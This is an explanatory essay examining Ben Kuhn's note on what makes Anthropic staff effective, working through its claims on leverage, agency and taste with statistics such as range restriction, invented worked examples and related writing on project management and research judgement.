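# Ben Kuhn's essay "Impact, agency, and taste" on doing valuable work

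## What the essay claims and what it rests on

"Impact, agency, and taste" is a short essay by Ben Kuhn about what sets apart the people who do the best work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Kuhn spent about eight years at the money-transfer company Wave, finishing as its chief technology officer. He explained in *Leaving Wave, joining Anthropic* that he changed companies because recent progress in AI had made him worry about how the transition would go for society.

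*Impact, agency, and taste* by benkuhn (2025) exists in two nearly identical copies. The copy on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in reasoning and in the risks of AI, is dated April 19, 2025, and an audio narration followed five days later. The copy on Kuhn's own site is undated, but it was up by May 4, when it was linked in *sunday links #12* (2025), a personal list of links. Kuhn's site index files the piece under "misc" and others under "essay", so it is perhaps fairest to read it as a working note.

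Of the three terms in the title, impact is the goal, and agency and taste are the traits Kuhn says a person needs to get a lot of impact out of an hour's work.

Kuhn thinks that what holds people back at Anthropic eventually comes down to leverage, the ability "to find and execute work that has a big impact-per-hour multiplier." He grants that across the general population, technical ability is the main thing that makes someone effective at research or engineering. But Anthropic hires only people with extremely high technical ability, so its staff differ less in ability than people at large do. The remaining differences still matter, but they "aren't quite as critical".

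The word "multiplier" implies that a person's impact is the number of hours they work times their impact per hour. Hours vary little among people with full-time jobs, since hardly anyone can work three times as long as a colleague. Impact per hour has no such limit, so if Kuhn is right about how widely it varies, it will account for most of the difference in impact between careers.

### Range restriction

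Kuhn's remark that Anthropic has "restricted the range" uses a term from statistics. Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation in a group already selected on one of the two variables. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives a clear example from Austrian medical schools, which choose students on an entrance examination alone. Only admitted students go on to have a record of academic success, and the examination predicts that success less well among them than it would among all applicants.

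A standard formula, due to Thorndike, estimates the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those who got in. Solved the other way, it gives the correlation that selection leaves behind:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the whole population, r′ is the correlation in the selected group, and u is the spread (the standard deviation) of ability in the selected group divided by its spread in the population.

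In an invented example, ability and output correlate at 0.50 in the population, and hiring cuts the spread of ability to 40% of what it was, which is roughly what a company gets by taking the top tenth of a bell curve. The correlation among those hired, r′, is then 0.20 divided by the square root of 0.79, or about 0.225. Ability accounted for 25% of the variation in output before selection (the square of 0.50) and accounts for about 5% afterwards. Stricter selection reduces the correlation further, but by less than one might guess, to about 0.18 if the company takes only the top hundredth. Kuhn is right that the remaining differences "still matter".

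Kuhn also avoids concluding that Anthropic should stop testing for technical ability just because it hardly separates the best people there from the rest. That would mean judging a test by how well it ranks the people who have already passed it, which the psychologist Cyril Burt called a "time-honoured fallacy". Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) quote his remark in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*.

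The step from there to a "bottleneck" is weaker. Thorndike's formula assumes that output rises linearly with ability, at the same rate before and after selection. An extra unit of ability then raises an Anthropic engineer's output as much as anyone else's. Selection only narrows the differences in ability between engineers. Range restriction therefore matters for which trait would help a manager rank the staff, but hardly matters for which trait an employee should try to improve. To draw a conclusion about what to improve, Kuhn needs another premise, perhaps that the returns to ability flatten out near the top (which would contradict the linear assumption) or that adults can improve their agency and taste more easily than their technical ability. He believes that practice improves agency and taste, but he doesn't compare this with how much people can improve their ability.

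The statistics also don't show that agency and taste predict what ability doesn't. In the invented example, ability leaves 95% of the variation in output unexplained. Agency and taste might explain much of that, but so might luck, long hours, a good manager, or joining a project just before it took off. Some of it will be error in judging whose work was best.

Anthropic probably hires on more than technical ability (Kuhn himself did a work trial there), which adds a further complication. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants with two nearly uncorrelated scores and admitted the top 20% on the sum of the two. Because a high score on one could make up for a low score on the other, the two scores had a correlation of −0.71 among those admitted. The correlation between the more useful score and later success fell from 0.57 among all applicants to 0.37 among those admitted.

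If the two scores were technical skill and initiative, an observer inside the company would see each as less important than it is. The two would also seem to trade off against each other, with the most brilliant engineers appearing short of drive, but only because of the hiring rule. Kuhn could therefore be underrating agency as easily as overrating it, because observations from inside a selected group are a poor guide to the size of these effects.

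The remaining support for the claim is Kuhn's own observation. He thought about which of his coworkers had done the best work and what they had in common. He was well placed to do this, and an insider can notice things that a questionnaire would miss. But he gives no measure of output, and he does not look for a comparison group of coworkers who had plenty of agency and taste but still achieved little. He also knew who had succeeded when he judged their traits, and it is easy to credit successful people with good judgement.

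Outside evidence suggests that Kuhn is at least partly right about agency. In *Meta-analysis of proactive personality on employees’ subjective career success*, from May 2026, proactive personality, a trait close to agency, correlates with job performance at 0.23 across 42 studies and 12,315 people, after a correction for measurement error. For proactive behaviour, meaning what people actually do, the figure is 0.38 across 29 studies. These correlations are respectable for a single trait but still modest (0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in performance). They also come from employees in general, not people selected for technical ability, and have no bearing on taste.

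### Four kinds of high-leverage work

Kuhn lists four kinds of work at Anthropic that tend to have a high impact per hour, or at least can when done well. He calls the list "extremely non-exhaustive". In all four, the time one person spends affects many other hours of work.

Tooling and documentation are the clearest example of leverage. A small fix to a tool can spare hundreds of users hours of debugging or clumsy workarounds. As a made-up example, if an engineer spends two hours fixing a confusing error message that would have wasted an hour for each of 300 colleagues, every hour of work saves 150. In a team of three, the same fix would save only an hour and a half per hour of work, so part of the leverage comes from the organisation's size.

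Identifying a promising research direction can have a larger effect. Kuhn's examples are the work on Claude's character and the work on computer use, in which the model operates a computer as a person would. Both began as a bet that some technique would work very well on some problem, took up only a fraction of one person's time, and became major influences on Anthropic's research. One reader asked him when the earliest work on computer use took place and until when only one person was doing it. The essay gives neither date, though they would show how long such a bet can run before anyone else joins in.

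These two examples are also winners that Kuhn picked out afterwards. Suppose that one side project in twenty returns a hundred times the hours put into it and the rest return nothing (again, the numbers are invented). The winner's multiplier is 100, but a researcher choosing a side project today can expect an average of 5. That is still an excellent return, and starting with a fraction of one person's time limits the hours lost to failures, but nobody can work out the real figure without counting those failures. A reader on Kuhn's site asked a related question about which areas he had seen people prioritise and then learned had a low ceiling. The essay does not list any such areas.

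System design, the third kind, takes a small part of a project's time, but doing it well makes the finished system much better and saves a great deal of work in building it. A bad early decision can take an afternoon to make and then make things harder for everyone who works on the system afterwards.

Kuhn's last kind is collecting data and reading it closely. He writes that when his colleagues start looking at a new source of data, they almost always discover large problems, and their priorities change a lot as a result. He includes work that seems purely mechanical, such as "look at 100-1000 individual data points for anomalies." At Anthropic, he says, the most senior researchers and managers are the most obsessive about this task, even though it sounds like one for a junior hire, and they often find severe issues that the team would otherwise have missed.

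He doesn't explain this pattern, but a likely cause is that senior people know what a normal data point looks like and which oddities matter. A newcomer knows neither. A junior colleague told to look for three known faults will find those three but may miss others. A senior person can also act on a surprise at once by changing what the team does next. Another possible explanation is that senior people read raw data because they are free to spend their time as they like, but this doesn't account for the severe issues they find.

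The numbers 100 and 1,000 are also reasonable. If a fault affects one data point in a hundred, someone who reads 100 points at random has a 63% chance of seeing it, and someone who reads 1,000 will almost certainly see it. For a fault that affects one point in a thousand, the chances are about 10% and 63%. A reader who can recognise the faults will therefore find most of the common ones and a fair number of the rare ones in a few hours.

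### Agency and taste

Kuhn writes that finding high-leverage work has "two interrelated components", agency and taste. Agency is the initiative to try to make things happen, and the relentlessness and resourcefulness to make sure they succeed. Someone who starts many projects but abandons them therefore meets only the first half of the definition.

Kuhn uses "taste" to mean a good intuition for what will and will not work well, and he applies it at two scales. Taste "in the large" means picking important problems, and taste "in the small" means picking approaches that will solve them. In his experience, people usually become great at choosing approaches before they become great at choosing problems. That order is plausible, since someone can see an approach to a small problem fail within days and learn from it, but may take a year to realize that they chose a problem badly.

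Agency and taste are each of little use alone, because a person without taste is likely to work toward the wrong thing, and a person without agency is likely to get nowhere even when working toward the right one. This suggests that the two multiply rather than add, although Kuhn gives no formula. If someone scores 2 for agency and 8 for taste on an invented scale, the product is 16. One more point of agency raises it to 24, while one more point of taste raises it only to 18. On that reading, most people should work on whichever of the two they are worse at.

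A weakness of the essay's definitions of agency and taste is that they partly include success. Agency includes making sure that one succeeds, and onlookers mostly recognise taste by whether a person's choices worked out. Read strictly, the claim that the best coworkers have agency and taste is close to saying that successful people choose projects that succeed and make sure they do. To test the claim, someone would have to rate staff for agency and taste before the results were known, then compare the ratings with the results. The distinction is more useful for diagnosis, because someone whose last project disappointed can ask whether it was the wrong project or a good one that stalled, and the two problems call for different remedies.

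Kuhn thinks people improve at agency and taste mostly through practice with feedback from reality, and he suggests that the most important takeaway may be that readers have permission to try. The rest of the essay gives three pieces of advice for each that have helped him. For agency, he recommends working backwards from the root goal (the higher aim that an assigned project is meant to serve), relying less on permission and encouragement, and "making success inevitable", which means taking such full responsibility for a result that nobody else needs to worry about it. For taste, he recommends finding the area where one's judgement is best, thinking hard about what each option would lead to, and reflecting on one's thinking.

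## Choosing a project and seeing it through

Kuhn's three pieces of advice on agency follow the course of a project, from choosing it to finishing it.

### Working back from the root goal

Kuhn writes that one of the easiest ways to get more leverage is to keep the same goal and find a better way to reach it. A researcher might redesign an experiment to address the underlying question more directly. An engineer might build a rough tool that does most of the job for a fraction of the work, or realise that nobody needs the tool at all. The supervisor will already have tried to pick a good approach, but finding the best one takes a lot of time and attention. Supervisors are busy and know less about the details than the person doing the work, so they miss things.

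During Kuhn's work trial in late 2022, Anthropic asked him to build a custom scheduler, a program that decides which jobs run on which machines in its computing cluster. The default scheduler was making researchers' lives hard. After watching the team work for a week and thinking about the design, Kuhn began to worry about the upkeep, which would fall on the already overloaded team that owned the cluster. He suggested postponing the project. The root goal was to "keep the clusters working well", and he says the extra maintenance would have made the scheduler a net loss by that standard.

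A candidate on trial has a reason to build what he was asked to build, so advising against it took some nerve, though the team could still have overruled him. His advice also depended on the week of watching, because he would not have learned from a design document how overloaded the team was. The example is weakened because the essay doesn't explain how he confirmed his verdict on a scheduler that nobody had built.

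This step goes wrong when someone misjudges the root goal. Supervisors have information that engineers lack, and an engineer who drops a dull task as pointless may discover that another team was waiting for it. People can also go too far up the chain of goals. Almost any scheduler looks trivial beside the goal of making AI go well for the world, but that comparison doesn't help anyone decide whether to build one. It makes sense to stop at the nearest goal that could change the decision, and confirming it with the supervisor takes a minute.

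Supervisors can make this easier. In *How I've run major projects*, Kuhn (2025) advises them to give people a simple, high-level goal instead of a list of tasks. A good goal, for example, is to get two implementations of a model to produce identical test results. A bad one is to try three named techniques for finding a fault, since someone given it may try all three even if the first solves the problem. One reader who had led projects elsewhere replied that they were lucky to have even one person who could work from such a goal, and that others on their teams did useful work but had no curiosity about anything outside their specialty. Kuhn's advice may therefore suit Anthropic better than it suits most employers.

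Even people who understand the goal may not be free to act on it. In *Trust as a bottleneck to growing teams quickly* (2024), adapted from an internal Anthropic document, Kuhn recalls an engineering team with a tight deadline that built something it considered unnecessary because getting approval to leave it out would have taken longer. He thinks building it may well have been the right decision at the time, but the team would probably have moved much faster if it had built up enough trust to make such decisions quickly.

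### Acting without waiting for encouragement

Kuhn's second piece of advice is not to rely too much on permission or encouragement. He argues that the highest-leverage projects often don't look valuable in advance, or someone would already have done them. Colleagues may underrate what the project would achieve. This often happens with metrics and data collection, because nobody can predict what a team will learn from data it has never looked at. In other cases, colleagues may agree that the result would be valuable but think it too hard to get.

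Kuhn's example of apparent difficulty is a system for finding unhealthy machines in a data centre. The kernel, the core of a computer's operating system, keeps a log of messages, some of which indicate trouble. Someone Kuhn knew proposed to parse and categorise every type of message. Others thought this would take a whole team several quarters, probably because the work was so boring and detailed. But the person who proposed it was good at such work and finished in a couple of months. If Kuhn remembers correctly, the system saved hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

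In the other case, Kuhn was the sceptic. Shortly after he joined Anthropic's inference team, which runs the software that produces a trained model's answers, a couple of colleagues proposed rewriting the whole codebase because they found it overcomplicated. Kuhn knew the rule of thumb that most rewrites fail and take longer than people expect, but he also knew he lacked context, so he didn't push back very hard. The rewrite took about a week, immediately made the service at least twice as efficient (Kuhn calls the gain "integer-multiple"), and made further gains much easier.

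These cases don't show that scepticism is a good sign. Suppose that 5 of 100 ideas are excellent, and that colleagues doubt 4 of those 5 along with 86 of the other 95. Most excellent ideas then meet with doubt, as Kuhn says, but only about 4% of the doubted ideas (4 of 90) are excellent, compared with 10% of the ideas colleagues like (1 of 10). Someone who wants to go ahead anyway needs a specific reason to think the sceptics are mistaken. The engineer with the kernel logs had one, because the estimate of several quarters assumed the work would be done by people who found it tedious. Kuhn, by contrast, was relying on a general rule about rewrites, while the colleagues who proposed the rewrite knew the code.

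Kuhn suggests telling people about a plan instead of asking them to approve it, which still lets them object if they feel strongly. Moore (2022), in *Ask for no, don't ask for yes*, gives the example of a programmer who wants to add an automated check to the company's code. If the programmer asks "can we install action X?", a busy boss has to study the problem before answering, and the request may sit for weeks. Moore would instead tell the boss what problem the check solves and that he will install it on Monday unless he hears otherwise. The boss can still say no, but the work doesn't wait for a reply. Moore limits the tactic to matters within one's own role, and he considers a near deadline critical because people respond to it sooner.

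If nobody answers, a person who has stated an intention goes ahead, while a person who has asked for permission waits. In *What is Intent-Based Leadership?*, Marquet calls these defaults "action absent a veto" and "stasis absent approval". He commanded a nuclear submarine, where one might expect people to wait for orders.

Announcing a plan is also better than acting first and asking forgiveness later. Drawing on an article by Elizabeth Ayer, Byron points out in *radiate intent* that an announcement gives others a chance to stop a mistake or contribute something they know, and leaves evidence of good faith if the plan goes badly. The person who announces a plan also keeps responsibility for it, whereas asking permission passes some of the blame or credit to the boss. Byron recommends telling more people, more often, when the plan affects them more.

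All this assumes that the people affected see the message in time and feel able to object. One reader of Moore's post thought that giving a manager a deadline was extremely disrespectful, particularly if the employee knows the manager is slow to answer email. Another distinguished between announcing a prototype for review on Tuesday and announcing a change to the live system that day. This distinction is sensible because a prototype is easy to throw away if it turns out that the boss didn't reply because they were on holiday.

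Prototypes can also win over sceptics. When LessWrong's staff selected the essay for wider attention, the curator wrote that their chief executive sometimes doesn't like a colleague's idea, and that people start to believe in it only after someone has built a version. *decisions not dates* describes something similar with passkeys, a replacement for passwords. Once the team had a working implementation, they could see and settle the remaining trade-offs. The feature reached users without appearing on the roadmap. A prototype helps less with something like the kernel-log system, where most of the difficulty was in the number of messages.

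### Safe projects alongside risky ones

Kuhn expects some self-chosen projects to fail because the person misjudged their impact or difficulty. He advises treating these projects as bets and working on low-risk projects alongside them, at least until the person has a long record of choosing projects well. Otherwise, if a single risky project fails, colleagues may stop trusting that person to choose their own work.

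Adding one safe project to two risky bets protects a reputation more than adding two more bets would. Suppose that each bet has a 25% chance of success and that the outcomes are independent. A single bet fails 75% of the time, and four bets all fail 32% of the time (0.75 to the fourth power). If someone instead makes two bets and takes on one safe project with a 90% chance of success, the chance that all three fail is under 6%, and the chance that at least one of the bets succeeds is still 44%.

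The calculation assumes that the bets fail for separate reasons. Four projects that all depend on the same unproven technique are closer to one bet, so the chance of ending up with nothing rises back towards 75%. The bets also have to be small enough for one person to give each a fair trial, which is easier with a week's rewrite than with months of reading log messages.

### Failed bets and costs to other people

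Kuhn says that some attempts to act despite doubt will "probably fail", but both of his examples succeeded, as did his examples of research directions. The two cases therefore can't show how often colleagues are right to be sceptical.

Failures can also harm other people more than the person who made the bet. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg study a general form of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their scenario, several people want only the common good, and any one of them can take an initiative that affects them all. If each acts on personal judgement, the initiative will go ahead more often than it should, because one overly optimistic person is enough to start it.

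Suppose that five engineers can each make a change to a shared system, that the change would do more harm than good, and that each has a 20% chance of mistakenly thinking it a good idea. If their errors are independent and anyone who likes the idea goes ahead, the chance that somebody makes the change is 67%. If engineers announce the change first and any colleague can stop it, the chance falls to about 0.03%, because all five would have to be wrong. But vetoes can also stop good changes. If each of the four colleagues has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a good change, they will block it 59% of the time. This is a reason to favor Kuhn's condition that people should object "if they feel strongly", since colleagues with mild doubts would then let a change go ahead, while those with serious doubts would still speak up.

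The three philosophers propose a principle of conformity that would discourage acting alone. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that the philosophers concede the historical record does not support the principle. The dispute matters less inside a company, because colleagues can usually talk before anyone acts.

However, people do not always object when they should. *“Agency” needs nuance* retracts part of its writer's earlier advice to be bolder in asking for things. She had assumed that anyone who minded a request would refuse it, and later realised that some people find it hard to say no. She also describes missing five weeks of school, part of it a holiday, to study for an entrance examination. She still thinks the time off was worth it, but she explained her absence poorly and lost some of the trust she had built with her teachers over years. She also warns that in a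 community that admires agency, people may choose bold actions because they look impressive, even when studying quietly in their room would do more for their goals.

A failed bet also hurts some people less than others. Kuhn came to Anthropic after serving as a chief technology officer, so when he questioned an assignment, his view probably carried more weight than a new graduate's would have. He acknowledges this problem in his essay on trust, where he tells newcomers to accept that they start with incomplete trust. He mentions two managers whom he did not fully trust to set their teams' plans because they had joined about a week before. To earn trust faster, he suggests reporting progress more often than seems necessary and admitting early when something isn't going well. Managers can help by giving people a trial task and watching it closely.

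One reader of the essay on agency thought that fear of looking stupid holds many people back, and similarly proposed starting with low-stakes projects and then raising the stakes. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum calls this getting ambitious slowly, and recommends projects that are scary but at least 80% tractable. Each success brings the skill and confidence for something slightly bigger. Someone with big dreams and no tools to achieve them may otherwise fail repeatedly and learn little. A commenter replied that aiming too low had been one of their own biggest problems in the past, so the advice will not suit everyone. But it fits well with Kuhn's portfolio, because a newcomer can begin with projects that will probably succeed and add the long shots once a failure would no longer be the main thing colleagues know about them.

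### Making success inevitable

Kuhn's third piece of advice is about managing a project once it has started. He compares two people who both want to ship a project by the end of the month. One gets colleagues working on it as soon as possible. The other lists everything that has to happen by then and schedules it backwards from the shipping date, checking that there are enough people and that the critical path (the chain of dependent tasks that sets the earliest finish) is short enough. The second person also decides what to cut if the schedule slips and raises any delay as soon as it appears.

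Kuhn calls the first person a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a component that is supposed to handle something but leaves its users to deal with the details anyway. If the project is critical, someone else has to keep watching it. Kuhn admits that nobody can make success inevitable, but says getting closer makes a huge difference. People who can come close are rare, and their number typically limits how many things a company can do at once. So someone who learns to do this finishes a project and also frees up a manager.

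In *How I've run major projects*, Kuhn describes writing a "detailed plan for victory", a list of concrete steps that ends with the goal achieved. In his experience, large projects often fail because nobody panics early enough. Comparing progress with the plan is the best way he knows to tell how badly things are going, and so when to ask for help or cut scope.

He also keeps a ranked list of the biggest open questions, which more or less becomes the project's list of priorities, because getting complete information has usually been the hard part. Before one training run, tests on newly delivered chips found that one aspect of performance was poor. The company supplying the computing power put a large team on the problem, but Anthropic had given it an outdated benchmark, so the team was working towards the wrong improvements. Kuhn ended up calling his counterpart there at nine in the morning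 and six in the evening so that each side could respond sooner to what the other discovered.

During a crisis, Kuhn reviews the priorities several times a day, often without changing anything. Changing them too often wastes time on switching between tasks, so he likes to have people working on each of the top few problems at once. If the third becomes the most urgent, someone is already working on it.

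The method has limits. Three months before the launch of a new implementation of a model, a detailed list of the remaining work showed that the schedule would be very tight. The team asked for help, and another team lent it someone who sped the project up a fair amount. But the planners had massively underestimated a few components, and the launch still ended in a crunch. Kuhn blames inexperience at estimating such tasks and says the planners were "too cowardly" to add enough slack. They also checked progress against the plan too rarely and raised the alarm too late.

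A LessWrong reader had asked how good managers make schedules work despite the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. An invented schedule suggests an answer. A project has a deadline of 20 working days and four tasks that must be done in sequence: 5 days of design, 5 of building, 4 for an optional dashboard and 4 of testing. These total 18 days, which leaves room for an overrun of only 11%. If every task takes 30% longer than expected, the project takes 23.4 days.

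The first task, however, takes 6.5 days instead of 5. A manager who checks then can assume that the remaining tasks will overrun by the same proportion, and drop the dashboard. The project then takes 18.2 days, including the overrun, and meets the deadline. If the manager first checks on day 19, the dashboard is already built and testing has barely begun, so dropping the dashboard saves no time. With a four-day cut agreed in advance, the project can still meet its deadline with an overrun of up to 43%, as long as somebody notices the overrun early.

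The estimates in this example are just as wrong in the version that succeeds, but the project stays on schedule because the manager measures the error early and has already decided what to give up. This works less well if the first tasks run on time and a later one overruns, as may happen when a team has badly underestimated only a few components. Kuhn's list of open questions helps here because it prompts people to investigate the least certain parts first.

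Another reader, commenting on *How I've run major projects*, asked whether every step needs a date. In the starter kit for his staff, Kuhn recommends target dates for intermediate goals, but says many research projects are hard to plan more than a couple of weeks ahead. Beyond that, he makes the milestones vaguer or drops them. He also likes to state milestones as probabilities, such as a 75% chance that a technique will work.

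To work this way, Kuhn cleared his schedule for each of his crisis projects and spent at least six hours a day on coordination, which one reader called "a real luxury". He also had enough technical knowledge and enough of the company's trust to make most decisions about priorities himself. For ordinary projects he suggests a lighter version, with a half-hour meeting and a short written update each week.

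Making success inevitable also conflicts somewhat with taking risky bets, because nobody can guarantee a project that has a 25% chance of working. Someone who tries may keep working on it long after the evidence suggests it will fail. The owner can avoid this by taking responsibility for the root goal and dropping the project if it stops serving that goal, as Kuhn did with the scheduler. Even for a long shot, the owner can promise to test the idea fairly by a set date and report the result promptly, so that colleagues don't have to keep checking.

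## Improving one's judgement of what will work

Finishing a project is only useful if it was worth doing. Kuhn describes taste as the quality of a person's "predictive models and search heuristics". People use predictive models to judge what will happen if they run an experiment or write a document in a particular way. Search heuristics are the habits that bring good options to mind.

A simple formula, which is not in the essay, shows how the two work together. Suppose that someone thinks of several options whose true values follow a bell curve, estimates the value of each, and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option beats a typical one by

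gain = r × m

Here r is the correlation between the estimates and the true values, and m is how far the best option lies above the average, in standard deviations. m is about 0.56 with two options, 1.54 with ten, and 2.51 with a hundred. If r is 0.5, choosing among ten options gains 0.77 standard deviations, and among a hundred, 1.25. If r is zero, having more options doesn't help.

Feedback improves one's judgement of what will work, and it comes sooner for approaches than for problems. That would explain why Kuhn sees people become good at choosing approaches before they become good at choosing problems.

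### What everyone else seems bad at

Kuhn first advises people to find out where their taste is best. In his experience, two people's best areas rarely overlap much, and an area can be as narrow as designing a language model's personality or guessing which blog titles will do well on Hacker News, a technology forum. People often underrate their taste because they expect it to feel like being clever. To Kuhn, it feels more as if everyone else is oddly incompetent, so he suggests asking what other people seem "mysteriously bad at". Someone on a very strong team may not find an answer, and can ask instead where the most people seem least competent.

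The LessWrong curator had heard this idea before but had not thought of using it deliberately to find out where to trust one's own taste.

Other people's choices also look foolish to anyone who doesn't know their constraints. An engineer may think a neighbouring team is mysteriously bad at documentation, not knowing that the team is about to retire the tool. People can't tell from the feeling alone whether they have good taste or are missing context, and Kuhn wrongly doubted the inference rewrite partly because he lacked context.

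The answer to Kuhn's question is therefore a hypothesis. The easiest way to test it is to ask the other team why they work as they do. If that doesn't settle the matter, the engineer and a colleague can each write down their predictions for a series of cases. If they make forty yes-or-no predictions and agree on thirty, only the other ten can help show whose judgement is better. An engineer who was no better than the colleague would be right on at least seven of those ten 17% of the time, but on at least nine only about 1% of the time.

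### Predicting before choosing

The second practice is to think hard about a decision and explicitly predict the result of each option. Whenever Kuhn asks one manager he admires for advice, the manager asks what he thinks will happen, and Kuhn finds it "kind of silly" how often this makes him realise something new. In his view, thinking at length is particularly useful for deciding what to work on, for all kinds of design (experiments, systems, organisations, essays), and for working out how a past project could have gone better.

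Kuhn adds that people can revisit their predictions afterwards "for bonus points". One LessWrong reader with a poor record of doing so was relieved to see it called a bonus. Revisiting predictions is probably more important than that, because although making a prediction can clarify a decision, people have to check the result to correct a bad model of what will work.

The essay offers no way to score predictions, but forecasters have a standard one called the Brier score. For each forecast, they square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), then average the results. Lower scores are better. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) uses a version that doubles the scores, and explains that the rule gives forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs.

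Suppose someone gives five projects chances of success of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, and the second and fourth fail. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.64, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.228. Always saying 0.5 would have scored 0.25, which is slightly worse. But someone who knew only that three in five such projects succeed could have scored 0.24 by saying 0.6 every time.

Five forecasts are also too few to prove skill. If each project had had an even chance of success, the same forecasts would have scored 0.228 or better in 9 of the 32 possible combinations of outcomes, or 28% of the time. Collecting enough forecasts about whole projects could take many years. Predictions about next week's experiment accumulate much faster, but they mostly test taste in approaches.

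Kuhn warns that people who overthink may need to do the opposite of what he advises. His own experience also suggests that thinking harder doesn't help until a certain point. He recalls a "pretty clear phase transition" in software design, after which he could improve his designs by thinking about them more. He then worked through many possible improvements, most of which he never implemented, but a few became major wins.

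The curator asked how much skill in a domain someone needs before thinking in advance helps much, and the formula gives a rough answer. For a beginner whose estimates correlate with the truth at 0.1, considering ten designs instead of two adds only 0.10 standard deviations, which probably isn't worth the time. The beginner would probably learn more by building one of the two designs and seeing what goes wrong. At a correlation of 0.6, considering ten designs instead of two adds 0.59 standard deviations.

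### Reviewing what happened

Kuhn's third practice is metacognition. He writes that many of the most effective people he has worked with also reflect the most on their own work and their team's. In one of his examples, a team that has learned a lot from new measurements changes its heuristic and assumes that whenever it isn't looking at data about something important, it is probably missing a serious problem. A team might also notice a recurring mistake, such as putting off better tools because the work always seems nearly done. It might see that it should have thought about some question earlier, or that it has too few people with a particular skill. People who notice such things often share them with colleagues and schedule retrospectives, which are meetings to discuss how a project went.

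A heuristic becomes more accurate only if people count its failures too. A team will remember the measurements that revealed a serious problem but may forget the ones nobody learned anything from. Writing down predictions beforehand helps, because people who already know a result can easily persuade themselves they expected it.

Kuhn's best habit for encouraging reflection is a weekly review. When he first described it, he spent three to four hours on it every Saturday morning. He reread parts of his favourite essays of life advice, went over the week's events, and wrote notes on a list of topics. He regularly asked himself what mistakes he had made that week and how to avoid repeating them. He also looked at his calendar and time-tracking data, which occasionally surprised him. The format has changed a lot since then, but he still does the reviews.

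The AI researcher Neel Nanda, in *Post 39* of his blog, recommends setting a regular time to step back, because the problem in front of him always feels urgent and stepping back never does. A reader on Kuhn's site wrote that after letting weekly reviews lapse, they gradually began jumping between emergencies without paying much attention to the broader picture.

The reviews are weaker evidence about taste. Most of the gains Kuhn lists came from better routines, more energy and fewer distractions. Removing distractions that his time tracker had flagged raised his focused time by 50%, and a very bright lamp gave him back about an hour a day in winter. These changes mainly gave him more useful hours and don't show that he got better at choosing what to do with them.

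### Olah's exercises

Kuhn once doubted how much people can learn about judgement from others. In *Think real hard*, he recalls asking many people how to become a better programmer and getting unsatisfying answers. He became much better over four years, but through constant small improvements. He concluded that great programmers differ from him mostly in the underlying models that generate good advice, and that these models seem "nearly impossible to communicate".

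Even so, his later essay recommends exercises by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, several of which rely on other people. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah (2021) argues that taste is hard to develop because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. The exercises give feedback on many more ideas, though the feedback is worse.

In the first exercise, which Olah considers probably the most useful, a researcher lists ideas and asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10. The researcher reflects on the ratings, then discusses any remaining disagreements with the mentor. The discussion matters because a rating alone conveys almost nothing about how the mentor judges ideas.

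An invented example shows why poor feedback can be worth having. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether their liking for complicated methods is a mistake. A finished project gives the right answer 80% of the time, and a mentor's rating of one idea gives it only 65% of the time. The majority result would be right 90% of the time with three projects and 94% of the time with 25 ratings. The projects might take a year and the ratings an afternoon. However, the calculation assumes that the mentor's errors are independent from one idea to the next.

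Olah's second exercise is for researchers to notice when someone else tries an idea they have had, and to compare the result with what they expected. This lets them learn a real outcome without testing the idea themselves, but failures often aren't published, so the results they see will be too encouraging. He also suggests interviewing researchers about how they choose problems, and reading the history of science to learn why some people worked on important questions that their contemporaries ignored. The last exercise is for researchers to ask where their own taste, and their research community's, has been wrong over the last few years.

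Olah warns against trying to pick a perfect problem before doing any research. He suggests helping with someone else's project first, which gives a newcomer practical knowledge without a long commitment. For people who can't let go of a direction, he recommends setting aside a week or two to list the alternatives and ask which they would choose if they were starting again.

In 2025 Nanda gave a similar account of why taste develops slowly. He compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that starts out poorly set up and needs a lot of varied training data. Research supplies few examples, especially about which problems to choose, so researchers should look for more examples and learn more from each one. A mentor helps with both. Nanda advises predicting the mentor's answer before asking for it, investigating any surprise, and then paraphrasing the mentor's reasoning. Researchers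 learn more from each conversation this way than by asking for a score.

Nanda and Kuhn differ somewhat on how far taste carries over from one area to another. Nanda applies the term to every unclear decision in a research project, and thinks that improving at one kind of decision often helps with the others, although taste from other fields often transfers poorly. Kuhn stresses that taste is local. A researcher who practises on small decisions with quick results can become somewhat better at choosing problems if Nanda is right, but may only get better at small decisions if taste is as local as Kuhn believes.

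### When the mentor is wrong

More ratings reduce a mentor's random errors but not a consistent bias. If the mentor wrongly favours complicated methods, 25 ratings will make the student more confident in the same mistake. *TIGER* (2026) describes an AI system designed to learn a particular researcher's taste from their ratings and generate ideas to match. In an initial study, two doctoral students rated 227 ideas. Such a system learns what the rater prefers, whether or not those ideas would work, and a student who learns from a mentor's scores has the same problem.

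People may be biased towards familiar ideas. *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* analysed 2,078 ratings and found that evaluators gave higher ratings to ideas they said were more familiar. The analysis controlled for differences between ideas and between evaluators, but people may also remember an idea better because they like it. A mentor with this bias would underrate the kind of project that Kuhn thinks others overlook.

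Some researchers think students should listen to mentors less. Olah quotes Christian Szegedy, who says that most of his research errors came from heeding criticism from mentors he respected, and that people initially called most of his best work useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov tells students not to listen to their advisers at all, but admits that they could use this advice to reject the advice itself. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warns of survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored good criticism and failed are less likely to be giving advice. He also suspects that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own research agenda from the start.

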